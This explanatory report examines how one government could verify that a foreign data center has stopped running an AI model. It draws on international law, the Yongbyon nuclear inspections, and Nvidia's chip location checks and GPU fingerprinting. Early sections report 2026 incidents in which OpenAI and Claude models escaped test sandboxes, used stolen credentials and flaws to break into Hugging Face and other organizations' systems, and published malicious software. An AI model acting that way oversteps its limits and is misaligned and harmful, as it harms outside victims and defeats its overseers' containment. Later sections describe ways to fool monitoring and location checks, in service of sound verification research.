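# How governments could verify that a foreign data center has stopped running an AI model

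## What a government would have to confirm

Verifying that an AI model has stopped means giving one government good evidence that a particular model no longer runs in a data center in another country. A trained model is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It mostly takes place on AI chips, which are processors, usually GPUs, built for the arithmetic that such models need. An observer outside the data center would see no difference if one model stopped and another took its place.

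Few researchers studied how states could check each other's compliance with rules on advanced AI before 2023. The field borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it has complied, and the verifier is the party that checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a harsher assumption. It treats the prover and the verifier as governments, each colluding with all its domestic companies, and assumes the verifier would use inspections to steal the prover's model weights and code if it could. A prover that has complied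 may therefore still have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence.

### Why a state might demand a stop

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the question less hypothetical. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The test environment allowed them only to install software packages through an internal proxy. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the test's answers from the production database of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*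 (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used.

Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet through a connection that should not have been open and gained access to real organizations' systems. In one of them, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines within about an hour. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

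A government whose ministries or hospitals suffered such an intrusion might well want the model shut down, but it would start with little information of its own. In these cases, the victims learned from the developers which model had attacked them, and two of them did not know they had been attacked until the developer told them.

### What the law provides

Under the law of state responsibility, a state must stop a continuing wrongful act and offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* reproduces this International Law Commission rule with its commentary and case law. An arbitral tribunal held in 1991 that the duty to stop is beyond doubt customary law, so it binds even states that never signed an agreement on the subject. The duty also covers a state that has broken a rule several times and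 may do so again, which fits a series of separate intrusions better than a strict reading of "continuing" would.

The difficulty comes earlier, in showing that a state has committed a wrong. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, the acts of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state, which leaves the duty of care that international law "arguably" imposes on states that let others develop and deploy agents on their territory. States also disagree on what counts as a breach. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to a country's computer systems violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as one of three clusters of opinion. The African Union's position also concerns access by a state, so it would not apply to a company's test that goes wrong unless the home government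 failed in its duty of care.

Even if the demanding state clears those hurdles, Article 30 gives it no right to inspect. In the LaGrand case, which concerned American failures to tell detained Germans of their consular rights, the International Court of Justice accepted a commitment from the United States as a sufficient general assurance and let the United States choose how to meet its future obligations. The Trail Smelter arbitration is more useful to a state that wants specific measures, because the tribunal prescribed them for a Canadian smelter whose fumes had crossed the border. In the Rainbow Warrior dispute between New Zealand and France, the tribunal found that an obligation to keep two French agents on a Pacific island had expired, so the question of cessation no longer arose. An obligation to halt a model for six months would raise the same issue once the six months ended.

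The European Union's power is more concrete but covers less. Under the AI Act's Article 93, published by the European Commission as *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. The definition of availability, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers only what a business supplies to the EU market, whether for money or free. It therefore excludes a model that runs on a server in Texas or Guizhou and serves nobody in Europe. The Commission has held its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and may fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of December 6, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches and was preparing formal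 investigations. Stanciuc adds that lawyers disputed whether the Act's research exemption applied.

Two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. A foreign government could ask Washington to issue such an order, but it could not issue one itself or see what happened afterwards.

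That leaves agreement between states, and no agreement in force appears to provide for one state to confirm that another's model has stopped. Researchers treat such an agreement as still to be negotiated. Cankaya, for example, starts from the supposition that the United States and China might one day seek a deal. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the prospects of any such deal can depend on whether the parties can verify it. They think that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centers could become possible within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment.

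### Four claims inside one

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the more capable of the models involved, a research prototype. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. OpenAI brought in a security firm and two research groups, but by its own account it asked them to establish what the models had done during the incident. That work does not show whether the prototype has stayed off.

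A foreign government that received such a sentence would have to break it up. "It has stopped" contains four claims:

- The model is not running at the declared site, that is, at the data center which the prover has disclosed and opened to some form of checking.
- No usable copy of the weights remains at that site.
- No copy runs anywhere else.
- Nobody can restart the model without the verifier noticing.

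Each can be true while the others are false. OpenAI's statement amounts to a claim that the prototype is not running. It also suggests that a copy remains, since anyone with the key can make an encrypted file usable again. An operator can truthfully say on Monday that the model is not running, then load the file on Tuesday. Wiping every disk in the building does not remove a copy that someone has already carried out on a drive. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, clearing one site does very little about copies elsewhere.

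Unlike the other claims, the claim about restarting concerns the future, so no measurement taken on one day can establish it. The verifier needs either continued monitoring or a physical condition that makes a restart slow and conspicuous. Article 30 similarly separates cessation, which concerns the present, from assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, which concern the future. According to its commentary, assurances are usually verbal, while guarantees involve something more, such as preventive measures.

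### A dark site and a working one

The difficulty of showing that the model is not running depends heavily on what else the site is doing. If the whole data center must shut down, any computation on the AI chips is a breach, so the verifier does not need to know anything about models. A power meter would help greatly in detecting a breach. The inspection would also expose little confidential information, because an idle site processes no customer data.

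Few operators would volunteer for that. A large data center serves many users, so a prover would more naturally offer to withdraw the one model and keep running the rest. The chips and network would stay busy, and the verifier would have to distinguish one model's inference from another's using evidence that also contains the operator's trade secrets. Cankaya argues that a verifier can learn almost nothing about which models were running from the total amount of computing a site has performed or the share of it used for training. The design therefore calls for evidence on every pass of data through a model, detailed enough to identify that pass and tie it to a piece of hardware and a time. Even with sparse random sampling, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day.

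Less precise instruments could miss a small deployment. For example, if a site had 10,000 chips and sensors that could account for its computing to within 2 percent (illustrative figures), the work of 200 chips could go unexplained. That is a small share of the site's capacity, but it would be enough for an intelligence agency to run a useful deployment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit for sensors that measure things like power draw. They are no more hopeful about whistleblowers and staff interviews at this scale, because a small deployment needs so few people. They think devices that intercept data passing between chips, or security features inside the chips themselves, might still detect it, but they expect a determined state to be able to circumvent both until much more research is done.

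Baker and colleagues' paper mostly sets small deployments aside. It concerns large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Its sample rule on halts forbids further development or large-scale deployment of a model while the model poses unmanageable security risks. A demand that a model stop running is stricter, because it rules out small deployments too. This difference matters for a model that is dangerous because it can break into computers, since a few copies might be enough to do harm. Baker and colleagues write that it is not clear frontier AI has to run at scale to be dangerous.

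### Declared and undeclared uses

Within that limit, Baker and colleagues offer the most useful division of the work. The prover declares what large groups of chips it owns and what it does with them, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then checks that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

The verifier has to establish that the prover really did the computing it declared. Because an accurate declaration can still describe a violation, the verifier also has to examine the declared models and data for the forbidden property. For a stopped model, that means checking whether any declared model is the banned one, perhaps renamed or slightly altered. Undeclared computing might run on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it has never heard of. The verifier therefore needs to account for everything the known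 chips do and search the country for others.

A prover who only wants credit for something it did, such as running a safety test, needs only some of these four parts. To confirm at large scale that something did not happen, as with cessation, the verifier needs all four. The regime is then about as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the verifier would detect a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 10% of the time, the chance of catching a rational cheat is about 10%. Small violations can also add up, for example if a cheat hides some of the work at a known site and some at a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall threshold.

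Shutting down the whole site removes much of this work. Inspectors have no declared uses to examine, and the known chips should be doing no computation. Finding any unknown chips is just as hard as before.

The framework proposed by Baker and colleagues does not cover one of the four claims about a stopped model, that no copy of its weights remains. It tracks computing rather than stored files, because stored data takes up so little space. A verifier following this method would try to detect the model when it runs, but would not learn whether someone had kept a copy of the weights. The risk of a restart therefore lasts as long as the agreement, so the framework has the verifier repeat its checks periodically.

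### The cheat who must not be caught

It would be unreasonable to ask for certainty on any of this, and the better designs don't. They assume what cryptographers, following Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, call a covert adversary: one that will cheat if it can do so unnoticed, and otherwise would rather keep to the rules. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes. A covert one loses as soon as it fails to stay hidden once. In Cankaya's statement of the condition, cheating does not pay when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain:

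chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

Suppose a state would gain $1 billion from secretly running the model and lose $5 billion in sanctions and trade if it were caught. To deter the state, the chance of detection must exceed 20 percent. If the verifier examines one in every thousand recorded jobs, picked at random, and recognizes every forbidden job it draws, the chance of catching at least one of *n* forbidden jobs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance passes 20 percent at the 224th job and reaches 63 percent at the thousandth, so very light sampling is enough to deter heavy use. A dozen forbidden jobs would probably go undetected, but they are unlikely to be worth $1 billion.

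The arithmetic depends most on the assumption that every job is recorded, because sampling cannot find a job that is missing from the record. If the same state could move the model to a hidden cluster with a 10 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $500 million against a gain of $1 billion, so it would move the model. Cankaya adds that a prover can rehearse its evasions in secret, on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and attempt only the ones that work reliably.

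Ambiguity also weakens deterrence, because a record that fails to match may be caused by a covert job, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A prover who can pass off three in four detections as malfunctions faces a quarter of the expected penalty. In the example above, the chance of detection would have to rise from 20 percent to 80 percent to compensate. But if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The proposed remedy is to test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and to agree in advance on steps of further disclosure that will establish whether a mismatch was an error or deliberate cheating.

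Other states decide how to punish a state caught still running the model. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack, and they treat all of these penalties as separate from verification. Even certain detection will not deter a state that values the model more than it fears anything its rivals would actually do.

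## How inspectors confirmed the reactor shutdown at Yongbyon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, twice confirmed that North Korea had shut down its plants at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. Its inspectors monitored a freeze there from 1994 to 2002 and a shutdown from 2007 to 2009, although the government distrusted them. The case resembles a data center that has shut down completely, because almost any activity at the frozen plants would have been a breach.

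### The freeze

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a first report on its nuclear material. The plutonium it declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had more. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea then refused access to two sites that seemed to store waste. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the history of the fuel. The Agreed Framework, signed with the United States that October, postponed the dispute over past plutonium production. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and the plants that served them, and the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors in return.

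The freeze covered five facilities: a working 5-megawatt reactor, the plant that made its fuel, a reprocessing plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. The IAEA (2011) took "freeze" to mean no operation and no construction, at either existing facilities or new related ones. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022), although the agency's 2011 report dates their presence from May.

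An IAEA account from January 2003 describes 15 cameras running around the clock, metal seals on equipment and material, and inspectors working in pairs on missions of about two weeks. Anyone could break a seal, but not without leaving evidence. The inspectors normally visited more than one facility a day and told the North Koreans which ones the evening before. They also made surprise inspections within an hour. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) reports that three or four inspectors were needed during 1996, while workers were packing spent fuel into cans. North Korea had to announce maintenance work in advance so that inspectors would not mistake a repair for a restart.

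North Korea would not allow monitoring equipment at its waste tanks or let inspectors take samples where they chose in the reprocessing plant. The inspectors could check that the spent rods had been in a reactor, but not how much plutonium they contained. North Korean officials said they would discuss "other" facilities when "the time comes". These included waste sites and a pilot plant that North Korea said it had dismantled.

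Most of these refusals kept inspectors from learning about past activity, so they did less to weaken the narrower finding that the plants were idle. But that finding covered only what was on the list. In one building at the fuel plant, workers kept purifying uranium ore concentrate throughout the freeze, because that step fell outside the agency's safeguards.

### How the freeze ended

The freeze ended after a dispute over a program that the inspectors had not discovered. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told the North Korean official Kang Sok-chu that the United States had evidence of a secret program to enrich uranium, a route to a bomb that needs no plutonium. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* records that Kelly said Kang had acknowledged the program, and that Kang later denied it. North Korea's foreign minister said Kang had claimed only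 that the country was "entitled" to one. The IAEA wrote twice to ask whether the American report was accurate and got no answer. The consortium building the new reactors stopped North Korea's fuel oil shipments under the deal, and on December 12 North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives an almost daily account of what happened next. On December 21 inspectors reported that the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut the seals at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by December 24 they had reached the reprocessing plant. They covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. North Korea argued that the freeze came from its agreement with Washington and so did not concern the agency. It ordered the last two inspectors out, and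 they were due to leave on December 31.

The system worked as an alarm, but the response was slow. The agency's board met on January 6 and referred the matter to the UN Security Council on February 12. The council expressed its "concern" on April 9. The reactor had been running since about January, and North Korea announced that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June.

### Shutdown, disablement, dismantlement

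Six-country talks led to a second halt in 2007. North Korea agreed in February to shut down the complex, and an IAEA team arrived on July 14. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nyongbyon shutdown confirmed*, the team had ten members and took three days to confirm that the same five facilities were shut down.

The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) explains that the methods varied by facility. At the fuel plant, inspectors identified the essential equipment, photographed it and installed seals and cameras. At the reactor and the reprocessing plant, they added radiation monitors so they could still detect activity if a camera failed. For the two unfinished reactors, photographs and periodic visits were enough.

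A shutdown leaves a plant ready to run, so the next step was disablement, which meant physical changes that would make a restart slow but not impossible. American officials wanted a restart to take 12 months. Workers removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel plant, cut pipes in the reactor's cooling system and cut two of the four steam lines into the reprocessing plant. The final step, dismantlement, never happened.

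Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, inspected the work in February 2008. His report appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). Hecker estimated that North Korea could restart everything in 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if it finished unloading the reactor and gave up its unused fuel. If it dismantled the facilities, he expected it to produce no plutonium for 5 to 10 years. He also saw that North Korea was keeping all the equipment it had removed. It had slowed the unloading from 80 fuel rods a day to 30 because the other countries were behind with their promised aid.

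That hedge proved useful to North Korea. In September 2008 it had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant and moved some equipment out of storage. It put the equipment back by November, after the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Talks on verification failed in December. By then, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, North Korea had said that it never agreed to sampling at nuclear sites. It told the IAEA inspectors to leave on April 14, 2009, and they were gone two days later.

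The most visible step in disabling the reactor had been the demolition of its cooling tower in June 2008. Experts thought a new tower would take about six months to build. Instead, North Korea changed the cooling system in 2013 so that the reactor could run without one, and the agency saw signs of operation about four months after North Korea announced the restart.

### The plants nobody had declared

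In November 2010, North Korean officials showed visitors what appeared to be a uranium enrichment plant in a building at the Yongbyon fuel complex. They said it held about 2,000 centrifuges and that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. If that date is correct, the plant does not show that North Korea enriched uranium while the inspectors were there.

Older evidence is more damaging because it suggests that North Korea very likely had a secret part of an enrichment program while inspectors were living beside the frozen plants. Their seals and cameras did not reveal it. The IAEA found indications that North Korea could make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, before 2001 and had not declared this. The agency also judged that North Korea was very likely the source of hexafluoride supplied to Libya in those years. A suspected enrichment site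 at Kangson, near Pyongyang, also predates the hall at Yongbyon. In February 2008, with disablement well under way, North Korean officials told Hecker's delegation that no enrichment program existed.

So verifying a halt at a declared site doesn't show whether an undeclared one is running. Counting material gave better evidence of undeclared activity. The mismatch of 1992 pointed to hidden plutonium. Much later, the agency found that the fuel rods its inspectors had seen in 2009 were too few for the three full loads the reactor had needed to operate after 2013. The reactor must have received extra fuel, but the agency could not say from where. The halt was still useful for limiting plutonium production, because the sealed reactor was the only working one that produced plutonium for weapons.

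North Korea continued to expand enrichment after the inspectors left. A new building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to Financial News (2026), whereas the visitors in 2010 were told of six. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the exterior of a further extension at Yongbyon was complete by late October. The agency now has to track this expansion through satellite images and open sources.

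### A data center with the power off

A verifier could use almost all of the Yongbyon routine at a data center that had agreed to shut down. The operator would first give inspectors a list of every AI chip and server by serial number. Inspectors would then open a random sample of servers to check that the hardware matched the list. If the operator had replaced one server in 20 with an empty shell, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one shell (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

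Electricians would then disconnect every grid feed and the backup generators and batteries, which could otherwise keep part of the site running. Inspectors would seal the switches and the racks. Cameras would cover the electrical rooms, the aisles and the loading dock, because removing a server matters as much as switching one back on. The lights and cameras would need a small separate supply, with a meter to show whether anyone was drawing extra power. If Yongbyon is a guide, two to four resident inspectors with the right to enter any room within an hour could probably watch a large site.

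This would be strong evidence that the model was not running there. The inspectors would also notice a restart, for as long as they were allowed to stay. But the drives in the sealed racks might still hold the weights, much as the sealed pond at Yongbyon still held 8,000 fuel rods. The parties would therefore have to remove the drives or verify that they had been wiped.

Seals, cameras and resident inspectors are mature tools, although no state appears to have used them to keep a foreign data center shut down. The main weakness is that the operator could quickly reverse the shutdown.

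| Step | Time to reverse at Yongbyon | Time to reverse at a data center (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown under seals and cameras | Weeks, after the freeze ended in December 2002 | Hours to days |
| Disablement, with the parts kept on site | 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if completed | Days to weeks |
| Disablement, with the parts sent abroad | Not tried | Months, if replacements are scarce |
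| Dismantlement | 5 to 10 years | Months or years to rebuild the site, but perhaps hours to run the model at another |

In 2002 and 2003, the reactor took weeks to restart, and diplomats still could not keep up. If a data center could restart in an afternoon, they would have almost no time to act. A government that wanted time to respond would therefore need more than a shutdown, and could ask for the transformers, network switches or chips to be stored in a third country. North Korea could easily threaten to reverse disablement largely because the equipment stayed within its reach.

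### Why weights are harder to contain than plutonium

Even if a data center shut a model down completely, someone could have copied its weights, a problem the inspectors at Yongbyon did not have with fuel rods. Taking a rod from the pond leaves one fewer there, and whoever moves it has to handle heavy, radioactive metal. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send that out of the building in a little over two hours, and it would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

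Accounting, the method that best exposed what North Korea was hiding, therefore fails for weights. Inspectors can compare the waste from plutonium production with a declaration, but copying weights leaves no such residue. The operator's computers may have logged the transfer, but the operator controls the logs and could delete or alter them. Inspectors can still count chips, and if they found fewer than the purchase records list, they would have reason to look for a second site, though the shortfall would not show whether that site had the model.

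Hardware is also less of an obstacle to restarting an AI model than to rebuilding a reactor. Hecker thought North Korea would have to start over on its two larger reactors and lacked the industry to build them soon. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only commercial AI chips, which data centers all over the world already have. Running a single copy of a trillion-weight model takes perhaps one or two servers. If spare chips were hard to find, shutting down a large site could still prevent large-scale use, but it could not prevent a small deployment.

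Five months passed between North Korea's promise to shut down the Yongbyon reactor and inspectors' confirmation that it had done so. With that much notice, or even one evening's, an AI developer could copy the model to another site before inspectors arrived.

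## Nvidia's location checks and the Chip Security Act

Closing a data center achieves little if the operator can move its chips to another building and run the model there. Resident inspectors could watch for chips leaving, but a state that refuses to host inspectors might still accept location verification, which can be done remotely. It estimates where a chip is, usually from how fast the chip responds to a signal. The United States wants location verification for another purpose, to catch smugglers taking Nvidia's AI chips to China, and that demand has already brought one version to market.

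### From a delay to a distance

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, trace the method to a 2024 design by Brass and Aarne. It has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which ties the reply to that chip's key, and notes how long the reply took.

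Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal in glass fiber travels about 200 km. If one millisecond of the round-trip time remains after the verifier subtracts the signing time, the chip is at most 100 km away by fiber. It could be up to 150 km away if the operator has a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light.

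An operator can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply or sending it on a detour. Making it seem nearer is much harder, because even if someone moves the chip to another city and leaves a relay behind, the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply proves little, since network congestion can also cause it, so a sensible verifier would repeat the measurement many times and use the fastest reply.

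Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that operators can also cheat by cutting delays with fast links and dark fiber, which is cable that has been laid but isn't in use. This can fool a verifier who converts delays into distances based on ordinary internet traffic. Suppose replies from a data center 200 km away normally take 5 milliseconds because the traffic takes detours. A verifier who reads 5 milliseconds as 200 km would miss a chip 500 km away on a direct private line. The verifier can close that loophole by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light, but a 5-millisecond reply then shows only that the chip is within 750 km. Operators can also exploit the time allowed for signing. If the verifier allows 6 milliseconds and the operator finds a way to sign in 5, the chip can be up to 150 km farther away than the calculation suggests.

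A single server can only place the chip within a circle around that server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a millisecond, it can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, because light would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip. But the circle also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. With more servers the verifier gets more circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap. Using several servers also protects against a compromised one, since anyone who controls a server can invent the times it reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats converting delays into distances and combining those distances as technical problems. It notes that high accuracy could matter most for chips close to the border of a country under export controls.

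Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating data center GPUs. They have no satellite receiver, and the signals are too weak to reach reliably into a building full of metal racks. An operator could also feed a receiver counterfeit signals, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists protection against that as an open research question.

### What Nvidia offers

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, published in The Standard). Nvidia had shown the software privately but had not released it. A company official said its estimates would be about as accurate as those of other internet-based services, and Reuters' sources said it could indicate which country a chip was in.

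In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to monitor power use, temperatures and failing parts. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This was a sensitive point because China's cybersecurity regulator had summoned the company to answer questions about backdoors.

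The product, Fleet Intelligence, went on general release in May 2026 and is free. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, the service also checks a signed report from each GPU on its identity and firmware, either daily or on request. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed report. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can send only the readings. Nvidia's technical description says customers can group servers enrolled at the same location, but it does not explain how the service would catch a customer who gave a false location.

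On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's judgment that this was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia also makes joining a monitoring program a condition of official partner status in that region.

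Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no total for GPUs in use, so the share covered is unknown. It is probably small, since Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Nvidia also gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused.

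Checks based on delay are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News cites from a Tech Times report. A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in roughly a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centers in the same city it is in.

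This explains why researchers rate the method so differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimates that it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high because export controls often require knowing only which country a chip is in. They note that a rudimentary version already works on H100s. They also cite modest costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

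### Telling a chip from a decoy

Timing a reply shows where the secret key is, but the key may no longer be in the chip. An operator with a good laboratory might extract the key, send the chip elsewhere and leave a decoy to answer the challenges. Tee and Happel write that the Nvidia features that protect the key were not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and a government hosting the data center could have as much of that access as it wanted.

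Decoys can fool human inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly helped smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines. An inspector who checked only the serial numbers would not have detected the substitution. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

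Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter over many rounds and records the order in which they reach it. That order differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server also sends a number, called a seed, that changes which part of each unit races and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chips go on sale, the manufacturer would record their fingerprints for many unpredictable seeds. The verifier would later use each seed only once, so an operator could not replay an old answer.

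Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. They treated eight of the ten runs as the earlier record and used the other two to identify the chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs, they made no errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy extended down to 98.5 percent. The result is promising, but the sample was small. The chance of confusing two chips would grow with the number of chips on record, and they expect that larger fleets would need more runs.

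Preparing the records looks practical. A daily check for one year would need 365 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, that would take about 2.4 hours for each chip.

The 2.9-second running time is a bigger problem for measuring distance. A variation of 1 percent would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km along fiber. An operator who made the program 7 percent faster would save enough time for a signal to reach the far side of the world and return. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might overclock the chip or find a quicker way to run the program. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that the operator can't prepare for all of them. The program would still have to run much faster, or take an extremely predictable time, before it could locate a chip over the internet.

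An inspector at the rack could disconnect the server from the network, so that it could not relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere, then run the program and compare the result with the record. A dummy server would fail, and so would a different GPU carrying the right serial number.

Two other experiments suggest that the differences between chips are real, though they measured delays in reaching memory rather than races. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two GPUs of the same model. Their average delays were almost identical, but the pattern of delays across each chip's processing units differed enough to tell them apart every time. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the patterns of two Blackwell chips barely changed under heavy load. But those chips were different products, so the experiment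 does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel still want to know whether their own fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have spent a year and a half trying to make some form of tracking compulsory. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported on May 5 that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill to verify the location of AI chips after they were sold. Foster also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. That month, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with Foster's support, and it included the tracking proposal.

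The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Bill Huizenga's office (*UNANIMOUS*).

The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, which is that within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman counts about four options, including location checks by signal delay and periodic audits at the buyer's site. One of them would be enough, so the law could take full effect without any chip exchanging signals with a landmark server.

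The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diversion, but not a kill switch to disable a diverted chip. Leaving out the kill switch makes the bill easier for foreign buyers to accept, but it also means the U.S. government could not use the tracking to stop a model running abroad.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Inspectors at Yongbyon addressed this problem by making some visits with no more than an hour's notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and notes that the original bill had shorter ones.

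Supporters mainly point to chip smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, said a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga's office says smuggling networks and front companies still get around the existing controls. The advocacy group FDD Action's endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), argues that the bill would make those controls more effective. By December 2025, American prosecutors had brought cases against smuggling rings that had allegedly tried to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

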